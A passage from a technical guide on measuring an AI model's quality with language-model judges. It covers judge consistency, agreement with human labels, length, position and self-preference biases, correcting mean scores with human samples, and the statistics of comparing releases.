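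A larger judge can also be unstable at temperature zero. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested the April 2025 version of the full-size GPT-4.1 in October 2026. The judge compared two models' stored answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Three identical runs gave similar total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed their outcome (win, tie or loss) between two runs.

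The total barely moved because the changes nearly cancelled. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Most moved into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% switched from one winner to the other. On a rerun, 43.4% of prompts that had scored an exact tie changed, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner. Yorke deliberately picked two closely matched models, so a more lopsided comparison would probably be steadier.

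The rates of 13.6% and 21.2% are not directly comparable because Yagubyan counted departures from a majority, while Yorke counted changes between two runs. If 14% of verdicts on a task depart from the majority, two random runs will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

Other judges are more consistent. Ayyagari (*Pinned and Still Unstable*, 2026) reran four judges ten times at temperature zero and found flip rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, about 5% of individual verdicts flipped, but none of the ten models under test switched between beating the baseline and losing to it.

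All these judges are older than today's leading models, so the shop should measure how consistent its own judge is by scoring one set of stored replies twice. If the results resemble Yorke's, the team can still use the mean score, but it shouldn't investigate every changed verdict as a regression.

Stable verdicts alone are not a good reason to choose a judge prompt. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to return a verdict without reasons, the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun fell from 21.2% to 5.6%. But ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts, and the total score fell by about four points. Without human labels, nobody can tell which prompt gave the better verdicts.

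Repeated votes don't correct a judge that keeps making the same mistake. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested the very small Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, a set of paired answers designed to mislead judges. The model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Errors on repeated votes were correlated at 0.94 or higher for the Qwen3 judges and at about 0.7 for the stronger MiniMax models.

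### Does the verdict match the right answer?

Teams often validate a language-model judge by counting how often it agrees with people. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared this raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, for 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen between paired answers, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, although its raw agreement was 84.9%.

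Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa. If the judge and the experts used "first", "second" and "tie" equally often, chance agreement would be 33%, and raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. However, the raw figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, so handling ties badly would lower a judge's kappa more than its raw agreement. A team that reports raw agreement should say how it treated ties.

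Validity also depends on what the judge is asked to assess. JudgeBench labels record which answer is objectively correct, while MT-Bench labels record which one people prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 on JudgeBench and 0.49 on MT-Bench. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but stayed at about 0.45 on MT-Bench. Newer judges seem much better at recognising correct answers but hardly better at matching people's preferences, perhaps because those preferences differ. This is another reason for the shop to check tone scores more closely than factuality scores.

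A team can also test a judge by altering answers whose correct score it already knows. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a RAND tool that automates this. Some alterations, such as extra blank lines, a paraphrase or a longer version with the same content, should leave the score unchanged. Others reverse the correct verdict, so the judge's should change too. The researchers tested judges from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four benchmarks and found no judge that was reliable on all four.

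They conclude that layout changes generally do more harm than paraphrases, but the evidence is mixed. On HarmBench, which tests whether judges recognise harmful content, average accuracy was 72% after a paraphrase and 50% to 62% after layout changes. On student essays marked from 1 to 6, judges gave the expected score only 35% to 53% of the time after layout changes, but layout wasn't the main problem, because they gave it only 38% of the time on unaltered copies. On a third benchmark, paraphrases did more harm than layout changes. Most tests used about ten samples, so a single answer could move a judge's result by ten percentage points. The shop would learn more by running the same kind of test on its own replies.

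Judges can also override the reference answer in their prompt. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade answers against them. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the same as guessing, since half the answers matched the reference. It often rejected answers that agreed with the reference because they contradicted what it had learned in training. More detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning prompts didn't solve the problem. The newer GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

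A judge's general knowledge is less likely to conflict with a shop's refund policy than with a scientific fact, but an unusual policy could still cause grading errors. The team can test for this by changing "30 days" to "17 days" in a few policies and seeing whether the judge accepts replies that say 17.

### Length, position and self-preference

Random errors shrink in an average, but a bias pushes scores in one direction however many replies the judge reads.

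Model judges may favor longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 clinical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. After adjusting for which model wrote the answer, the researchers found that answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Some of this preference may be justified, because the rubric rewarded completeness and longer answers can contain more of what a doctor needs. Physicians had not yet finished their own review of the answers.

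Padding gives a cleaner test because it adds words without adding useful content. Yang and colleagues found that their measure of padding bias fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no length effect in any of their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. But they used a single comparison prompt, and a simple correlation can miss a bias towards length if the longer answers also tend to be worse.

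**Position.** When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the result. Reversing the order changed 14.7% of verdicts by MiniMax-M2.7 and 32.0% of those by Qwen3-1.7B. In Norman and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were 0.2 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's were 12.5 points away, even though they were almost perfectly repeatable. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. The problem doesn't arise when the shop scores replies one at a time.

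**Self-preference.** A judge may favour answers from its own model. It may also rank them highly because they are good, so Ansari and colleagues compared its ranking of each answer with the other judges' rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

The average was 1.22 places out of eight, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges weren't told which model had written each answer, and naming the models slightly reduced the effect.

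Two other studies found much less self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) looked at cases where a judge preferred its own inferior answer. The researchers replaced that answer with an equally inferior one from another model, and the judge often preferred that too. Difficulty in judging hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, mostly in older models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, then scored one another's selections. After the researchers controlled for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that barely varied their scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points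 on a seven-point scale.

These results can be consistent if self-preference comes largely from style. A model that favors a certain layout or level of detail will write that way and give higher scores to other models' answers that do the same. Ansari and colleagues' method holds answer quality constant, but it can't distinguish a preference for the judge's style from a preference for the judge's own answers. Either preference would distort a comparison between two models.

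Authorship labels can create a bias where there was none. In Chae and colleagues' second experiment, judges scored the same selections about 0.4 points higher when the prompt labeled them "your own selection" than when it attributed them to another language model. The shop should therefore leave authorship out of its judge prompt.

### Correcting the mean with a small human sample

If people score a random sample of the replies, the team can measure the judge's average error and remove it. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) credits the general method to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023). For a mean score, the calculation is short:

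corrected mean = judge mean + average of (human score − judge score)

Suppose the judge gives 2,000 replies to different customers a mean factuality score of 0.82. People and the judge then both score another 200 replies, drawn at random from the same release. The human scores are lower by 0.05 on average, so the corrected mean is

0.82 + (−0.05) = 0.77

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for pass/fail scores, whatever the sample sizes, if the two samples are independent and come from the same population. The same reasoning works for graded scores. Each sample contributes its own error:

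standard error = √(s²/n + g²/m)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the judge's scores on the *n* replies that only the judge scored, and *g* is the standard deviation of the human-minus-judge gaps on the *m* replies that both scored. If *s* is 0.25 and *g* is 0.20, the standard error is

√(0.25²/2,000 + 0.20²/200) = 0.015

The uncorrected mean of 0.82 looks more precise than the corrected mean of 0.77 because its standard error, only 0.006, measures just how much the judge's mean would vary with a different sample of replies. It doesn't account for the judge's scores being 0.05 too high on average.

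The judge is more useful when the gap between its scores and human scores varies less from reply to reply. In the table below, human scores also have a standard deviation of 0.25, so 200 human scores without a judge would give a standard error of 0.018.

| Standard deviation of the gaps | Standard error of the corrected mean | Human scores needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
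| 0.10 | 0.009 | 769 |
| 0.20 | 0.015 | 270 |
| 0.30 | 0.022 | 130 |

In the last row, the team would do better to ignore the judge and average its 200 human scores. Scoring more replies with the judge would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the human sample.

The correction applies to the mean and leaves individual scores as unreliable as before. In Tiwari's study, LLaMA-3-8B scored answers 23 points too high on average. Subtracting 23 from every score would fix the mean, but the correlation with human scores would still be 0.275. The labelled replies also have to be a random sample. If the team labels only the replies that customers complained about, it will measure the judge's error on those replies and apply it to all the others.

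### When a bias cancels between releases

A team that only wants to know whether a release is better may not need the correction. If the judge scores every reply 0.05 too high, releases with true means of 0.77 and 0.74 will score 0.82 and 0.79, which is the same drop of 0.03.

A bias towards length doesn't cancel out if the new release writes longer replies. Suppose its replies are twice as long and the judge adds another 0.04 for the extra length. The new release will score 0.83, and the real drop of 0.03 will look like a gain of 0.01. Self-preference can have a similar effect if the shop moves its assistant to a model from the judge's own family. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher on average than judges from other families did, though this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers.

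The bias in pass/fail scores can change between releases even if the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. By the same formula as for a string check, it would pass 72% of replies from an old release that gets 70% right, and 78% from a new one that gets 80% right. The score is two points too high for the old release and two points too low for the new one, so a real gain of ten points appears as six and is easier to miss among random errors.

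Applying the old release's average gap to the new one would make matters worse, because it would lower 78% to 76%. The researchers instead estimate the two acceptance rates from human labels and solve for the true share of correct answers:

true share = (pass rate − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3)

This gives the correct values, 70% and 80%. It works even when the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers, provided the acceptance rates stay the same. Longer replies could also change those rates, for instance by making the judge accept more wrong answers.

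The safest course is to label a fresh random sample from each release and correct each mean separately. This takes many labels. Even with 200 per release and the earlier standard error of 0.015 for each mean, the standard error of the difference is about 0.021, so a drop of 0.03 could easily be chance. The team could label new samples only for releases that change the underlying model or noticeably change the length or layout of replies. For a warning that takes less work, it can add harmless padding to some of the old release's replies and see whether the judge's scores rise.

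None of these biases will cancel out if the team changes the judge between releases. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges on 600 question-and-answer pairs in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* More detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models shifted it by up to 56.1 points, although accuracy rarely changed much. After changing the judge's model or prompt, as after revising the rubric, the team has to rescore the previous release's stored replies.

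## How many items and repeated runs does a mean score need?

Even with an unbiased judge, a mean score varies by chance. Suppose the shop shortens its system prompt and the mean tone score on its 200 prompts falls from 0.80 to 0.77. The shorter prompt may have made the assistant curt, the assistant may have happened to write a few clumsy replies in that run, or the judge may have marked down a few good ones. To find out how large a drop chance alone could produce, the team needs to know how much the tone of the assistant's replies varies between runs and how much the judge's scores vary for the same reply.

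### Three sources of random error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an eval suite as a random sample from a much larger population of questions. The variance of a score then has two parts. One arises because some questions are harder than others, and the other because the model answers the same question differently each time. If a judge does the scoring, its own inconsistency adds a third:

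score variance = item variance + generation noise + judge noise

Suppose the shop's figures for tone are 0.020, 0.015 and 0.005, which add up to 0.040. With *n* items, *K* answers per item and *J* scores per answer, the standard error of the mean is

standard error = √((item variance + generation noise/K + judge noise/(K × J)) / n)

With one answer per item and one score per answer, the standard error is √(0.040/200), or 0.014. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, so a score of 0.80 has an interval of about 0.77 to 0.83. Adding items reduces all three terms, but adding answers per item does not reduce the item variance.

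*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula with an extra term for how strict each judge is compared with a panel of judges. Adding items or answers does not reduce that term, but like any constant bias, it cancels out when the same judge scores both releases.

### Comparing two releases on 200 prompts

The usual test divides the drop by its standard error to get a number called *z*. If the two releases were equally good, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time.

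Suppose first that each release answered its own random set of 200 questions. The variances of the two means add, so the variance per item is 2 × 0.040 = 0.080. The standard error of the difference is √(0.080/200) = 0.020, so a drop of 0.03 gives a *z* of 1.5, which chance could easily explain.

In practice both releases answer the same 200 prompts, so the team can subtract one score from the other on each item and average these paired differences. An angry message about a lost parcel is hard to answer gracefully, and it lowers both scores. Subtraction removes most of that shared difficulty. If the releases' expected scores on each item have a correlation of 0.9, the item part of the variance falls from 0.040 to

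2 × 0.020 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.004

The noise doesn't cancel, because each release generates its own answer and the judge scores each answer separately. Generation noise still contributes 2 × 0.015 and judge noise 2 × 0.005. The total is 0.044, the standard error is 0.0148 and *z* is 2.0.

The 0.9 is the correlation between scores averaged over many answers. Single scores contain noise, so the correlation between them would be only 0.45. That low figure doesn't mean pairing has failed.

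If each release generates four fresh answers per item and the judge scores each answer once, the variance from both kinds of noise falls to a quarter, and *z* rises to 3.6. If the judge instead scores one answer per item four times, only the variance from judge noise falls, and *z* is 2.2.

| Design | Item part | Generation part | Judge part | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different items, one answer each | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.0200 | 1.5 |
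| Same items, one answer each | 0.004 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.0148 | 2.0 |
| Same items, one answer judged four times | 0.004 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0135 | 2.2 |
| Same items, four answers judged once each | 0.004 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 0.0084 | 3.6 |

The last two designs use the same number of judge calls. Fresh answers do better whenever there is any generation noise, because each one also gets a fresh judgment. Even a perfectly repeatable judge would raise *z* only to 2.3 with one answer per item. Scoring the same answer again makes sense mainly when answers take a lot of time or compute to produce, such as when an agent works for an hour on each.

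Pairing and repetition also make each other more effective. Four answers per item without pairing would give a *z* of 1.9, about the same as pairing without repetition. Once pairing has removed most of the item variance, noise makes up 91% of the remaining variance, so repetition can remove a much larger share of it.

### How large the three parts are in practice

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured these components across more than 100,000 model pairs. Paired generation noise was usually larger than paired item variance. On MATH500, a set of math problems, the standard error from the choice of items was typically less than half the standard error from generation. For two versions of one model trained from the same starting point and tested on software tasks, the item standard error was about one sixth of the generation standard error. The shop's situation is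 closer to this second case, because successive releases often share most of their parts.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach the 5% significance threshold. Either pairing the scores by problem or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

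Wang also found that, as a rule of thumb for many evals with one answer per item, the standard error of a paired difference is close to that of one model's score. The shop's assumed figures fit this, at 0.0148 for the difference and 0.0141 for one model's score. But Wang's data all came from evals that mark answers right or wrong, so the pattern may not hold for judged scores of tone.

Evidence from graded free text gives less support to the shop's assumptions. Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench ten times each, and all five also scored the answers from 1 to 10. Generation noise was 0.266 for the small Qwen 2.5 7B and was estimated at zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The residual variance, which includes judge noise, ranged from 0.564 to 1.486 and was larger than generation noise for every model. It also includes any lasting tendency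 of a judge to favour certain answers, which repeated scoring wouldn't reduce.

A team with a strong model may therefore find that the judge adds more noise than the model does. Yagubyan attributes 44.7% of the variance in single-answer scores to noise within questions. By contrast, in the benchmark by Dalerci and colleagues, repeated scores of one answer had standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.054 on a 0-to-1 scale, or variances of about 0.002 to 0.003, which are less than the shop's 0.005.

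Repetition also helps a single release's score much less than it helps a comparison. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, which left little noise to average away. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model.

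This is compatible with Wang's results because item variance adds to the uncertainty of a single score but largely cancels in a paired difference. With the shop's figures, unlimited repeated runs would narrow the interval for one release's score by 29% and the interval for the paired difference by 70%.

### What repeated runs can't show

The spread between repeated runs measures only generation and judge noise, because every run uses the same items. If the suite happens to contain too many easy questions, every run's mean will be too high. Five runs with means between 0.79 and 0.81 therefore don't show that the score is accurate to about 0.01. For the shop, the standard deviation between runs is √(0.020/200) = 0.010, but the full standard error of one run is 0.014.

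The gap between the noise in the average and its full standard error widens as the team adds runs. With four runs, the noise is 0.005 and the full standard error is 0.011.

In an extreme example from Wang, two models answer 100 true/false questions, and neither ever changes its answers. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would always give the same scores, but the second model may be no better than the first, because a model that is right on half of all such questions has a standard deviation of 5 in its total on a random 100.

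Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of items adds uncertainty if the shop's 200 prompts stand for the questions customers will ask next month, but it would add none if the prompts were a complete list of the situations the assistant must handle.

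Suppose each release gives 100 answers per prompt and the paired drop is 0.005. For those 200 prompts, the standard error is 0.0014 and *z* is 3.5, so the new release is almost certainly a little worse on them. For customers' questions in general, the standard error is 0.0047 and *z* is 1.1, so the drop may come from a few prompts that happen to suit the old wording.

Pooling the runs as if every answer came from a different item gives the wrong interval in both cases. Zhou and colleagues had 495 results per model, from five runs on each of 99 problems. Treating these as independent scores produced an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the original 99. To generalise to new problems, the team should average the scores for each item, then calculate the standard error from those averages.

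No standard error corrects for a suite that isn't a fair sample, such as one built entirely from past complaints.

Repeated runs also use the same judge and the same wording of its prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring the variation from such choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications, and adding items didn't correct this. On a safety benchmark, differences among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the mean. Even if the shop compares releases with a single judge, it shouldn't present 0.80 as the score that any reasonable judge would give.

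### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the items are independent. Many suites contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one document. A model that misreads the document may get them all wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within groups of questions. Clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The standard error grew by a factor of 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same math problems in several languages, but by a factor of only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

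For groups of equal size *m*, survey statisticians multiply the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *ρ* is the correlation between items in the same group. Suppose the shop's 200 prompts consist of five questions about each of 40 policies. Suppose also that the shorter system prompt affects all five questions about a policy equally, so that the whole item part of the paired variance is shared within groups. With one answer per item, *ρ* is 0.004/0.044 = 0.09, the design effect is 1.36, and *z* falls from 2.0 to 1.7. With four answers, *ρ* is 0.004/0.014 = 0.29, the design effect is 2.14, and *z* falls from 3.6 to 2.4. Clustering does more damage in the second case because repetition has removed much of the noise that was hiding it. Only more policies would reduce the shared part.

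Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measures how much less precise a mean score becomes when test problems share templates. GSM-Symbolic contains school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. A small model's score on 100 of these problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. In the second case, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time.

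Going from five variants per template to ten reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%, because the correlation within templates was 0.74. Teams that have a model paraphrase a few prompts to make a larger suite therefore shouldn't count the paraphrases as independent items, though they can use them to test whether an assistant handles different wording.

The effect of grouping varies a lot. In SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, the typical correlation between tasks from the same project was about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects estimated the mean score only about as precisely as 26 tasks chosen at random.

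Clustered standard errors also need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tested a related method that resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one project. A sample from a single project cannot show how projects differ. The remedy is to estimate the correlation from earlier results that cover more groups.

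### Why lowering the temperature is a poor remedy

Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to reduce noise from random variation in its answers. This can turn generation noise into item variance.

His example is a true/false test. At normal temperature, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The item variance is 1/12 and the generation noise is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each question gets the same score, 0 or 1, every time. The generation noise disappears, but the item variance rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and the team can no longer reduce it by collecting more answers per question.

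Setting the temperature to zero can also change the mean. If the items' probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score is 2/3 at normal temperature and 3/4 at zero. In that case, a company that tested at zero but served customers at normal temperature would report a higher score than its customers' outputs would earn on average.

In two studies, lowering the temperature did little to reduce the noise in paired comparisons, although pairing could cancel some of the extra item variance. Wang compared temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Generation noise dominated at 0.8 and item variance at 0.2, but the total paired noise was similar. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) compared two ways of searching the web before answering, using word overlap to grade the answers. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to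 zero reduced disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of the comparison went from 2.36 to 2.38 points.

Outputs can also vary considerably at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model gave 80 different completions in 1,000 runs. The shop should test at the temperature its customers get, even if that is zero, and reduce the noise by averaging.

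### Small suites and scores near the ceiling

The 1.96 in these calculations assumes that the mean score is normally distributed, which is approximately true for a mean of many independent scores but may not be for a mean of a few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated pass/fail evals with 3 to 100 items and checked how often the usual intervals contained the true pass rate. The intervals were unreliable for the smallest suites. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so the shortfall for a suite of 200 items with a middling pass rate is probably small.

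The usual interval becomes seriously inaccurate when the mean score is near 0 or 1. If 198 of the shop's 200 replies pass a factuality check, the interval runs from 97.6% to 100.4%, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%. If all 200 pass, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the true pass rate were known with certainty.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for pass rates. The 95% Wilson interval is 96.4% to 99.7% for 198 passes out of 200, and 98.1% to 100% for 200 out of 200. So a model that passes all 200 items could still have a true failure rate of nearly 1 in 50. Bootstrapping, which resamples the items, did not give reliable intervals in their simulations.

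Paired comparisons have a similar weakness when few items change, so a suite of 200 items with scores near the ceiling can behave like a suite of 12. Suppose the new release fails nine items that the old one passed, passes three that the old one failed, and matches it on the other 188. The normal approximation gives a *z* of about 1.7, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. An exact calculation, which treats the 12 changed items as coin tosses, gives a 15% chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to three in either direction.

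A histogram of the paired differences is a useful check for graded scores. If most differences are zero and a few are large, the replies behind the large differences determine the result, and the team should read them.

### Choosing the number of items

The team can plan a suite by deciding which drop it wants to be able to detect. Let *V* be the variance of a paired difference on one item, and let *r* be the correlation between the releases' expected scores. With judge noise added, Miller's formula becomes

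V = 2 × item variance × (1 − r) + 2 × (generation noise/K + judge noise/(K × J))

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

where *d* is the drop. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. The table gives the number of items that the shop would need if they are independent.

| Design | Drop of 0.05 | Drop of 0.03 | Drop of 0.02 | Drop of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
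| Different items, one answer (per release) | 252 | 698 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Same items, one answer | 139 | 384 | 864 | 3,454 |
| Same items, one answer judged four times | 115 | 319 | 717 | 2,865 |
| Same items, four answers judged once each | 44 | 123 | 275 | 1,099 |

The shop's 200 items are too few to detect a drop of 0.03 reliably with one answer each. An observed drop of 0.03 gives a *z* of 2.0, but when a release is truly 0.03 worse, the observed drop will often be smaller, so it will cross the threshold only about half the time. Four answers per item raise the chance of detection to about 95%. With 200 items, the shop has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.042 with one answer per item, or 0.023 with four.

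Small item counts in the table are slightly too low, because the team also has to estimate the variance from those few items. For 27 paired changes, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports a smallest detectable effect of 6.4 points using the normal curve and 6.7 using a method that accounts for having to estimate the variance.

The shop needs a pilot to replace the assumed variances with its own. Both releases could answer 50 varied items four times each. The judge could score each answer once, except for one answer per item from each release, which it would score four times. The variance among repeated scores of the same answer estimates judge noise. The variance among different answers to the same item, using one score per answer, estimates generation and judge noise together. Subtracting the first variance from the second gives an estimate of generation noise.

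The estimate of item variance has to be corrected by subtracting the noise that remains after averaging each item's answers. With the shop's figures, the differences between the releases' four-answer averages would have a variance of 0.014, of which 0.010 is leftover noise and only 0.004 comes from the items. In Wang's test on MATH500 with five answers per question, omitting this kind of correction gave errors of about 70% even with 2,000 questions. The team should also calculate the noise for each item and then average it, because the spread of a few run totals gives a much cruder estimate.

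If suitable items are free, money is better spent on more items than on more answers per item. Ning and colleagues tested this with three designs that each used about 34 million tokens. The standard error was 1.03 points with 446 items, two searches per item and one answer per search. It was 1.18 points with 298 items and three searches per item, and 1.54 points with 174 items, two searches per item and five answers per search. A pilot on 96 items had predicted all three standard errors to within 4%.

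The shop's items aren't free, because someone has to write each one and check its policy text. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of repeats from the costs, and the same reasoning works for paired differences:

K = √((paired noise / paired item variance) × (cost of an item / cost of one more pair of answers))

The shop's noise ratio is 0.040/0.004, or 10. If a new item costs as much as ten extra pairs of judged answers, the best number of answers per item is √(10 × 10) = 10. But the shop can reuse items. If it uses an item for 20 releases, the item costs half as much per release as one pair of answers, and the best number falls to √(10 × 0.5), or about two. A team that expects to test often should therefore spend more of its budget on writing items.

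Each dimension needs its own calculation. Factuality scores that are mostly 0 or 1 have a larger variance than tone scores unless nearly all the factuality scores are the same, so a suite that can detect a small change in tone may miss an equally small change in factuality.

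## How should score means and spreads be compared across releases?

Even a large eval suite can show a drop that never happened if the team changes how it measures between two releases. Scores from two releases are comparable only if the following stay the same.

| Keep fixed | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Items, with their policy texts and reference answers | Someone removes ten hard questions and the mean rises |
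| Sampling settings | A lower length limit cuts off the end of long replies |
| System prompt | The team changes the model and the prompt together and can't tell which one moved the score |
| Judge version, prompt and settings | A stricter judge lowers every score |
| Rubric | A new line about exclamation marks lowers the tone scores |
| Answer parsing | The code that reads the judge's score fails on a new layout and records zeros |

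Sometimes a release changes the system prompt or a sampling setting. To measure the effect of a shorter prompt, the shop should change only the prompt and keep the model and everything else in the table the same.

The judge is the hardest of these to keep constant, because most teams use a model hosted by a provider. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) used a fixed judge version for its main results and checked the fingerprint that the provider returned with every call. It warns that when the provider returns no fingerprint, the model could change unnoticed under the same name.

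### Bridging a change of judge, rubric or items

Evaluators cannot always avoid changing judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade practice essays for a Brazilian national exam, and one provider withdrew its model partway through the study. Sunkavalli also compared older and newer versions of judges on the same 977 essays. All five version changes moved the mean score, by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Three lowered it and two raised it. A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good classes would have seen the mean fall by 133 points.

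A team can bridge such a change if it has stored its old outputs. The new judge scores the stored replies from earlier releases, and the plot shows both series wherever they overlap. Suppose the shop replaces its judge before the December release:

| Release | Tone, old judge | Tone, new judge |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| June | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| September | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| December | – | 0.76 |

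Tone rose from 0.74 to 0.76 on the new judge's scores, but joining the old series to the new one would show a fall from 0.81 to 0.76. Both judges' scores rose by 0.03 from March to September, so that part of the trend doesn't depend on the choice of judge. Likewise, when the rubric changes, one judge needs to score the same releases under both versions.

Re-scoring a few replies and subtracting the average gap of about 0.07 from the old series would take less work, but a single constant cannot correct a shift that differs between weak and strong replies. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested such corrections by having older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals alike, so a constant could correct its mean. The newer Gemma gave nearly the same average score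 as the old one but was stricter with weaker proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so a constant could not correct its scores. For both models, a straight-line conversion explained less than 8% of the variation in the gaps between old and new scores.

The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Re-scoring old replies with a judge like that would show almost no change between releases, so the team should keep the old judge or find another. Zhang and Yang recommend calibration only when the average score has changed but the order of the answers has stayed the same.

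Some changes in model rankings come only from noise in the judge's scores. *MedEvoEval* (2026), a study of simulated doctors, had two replacement judges re-score 2,520 saved outputs, and both judges' scores gave the same ranking of four models as the original. The original judge also re-scored 520 of the outputs to provide a baseline for that noise.

The shop can't use stored replies to compare releases on new items, because it never ran the old release on them. If the return window changes to 45 days, the shop can continue the trend on the unaffected items and start a second series with the new ones. To connect the two series, it has to run the old release on the new items with the new policy text, which it can do only while the old model is still available. A change of temperature also requires new replies from the old release.

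### What the spread adds to the mean

The variance distinguishes a release where every reply scores 0.80 from one with the same mean where 90% of replies score 0.87 and 10% score 0.17. In the second case, the shop also needs to know whether the low-scoring replies always come from the same prompts. The table assumes that the shop generates many answers to each of its 200 prompts.

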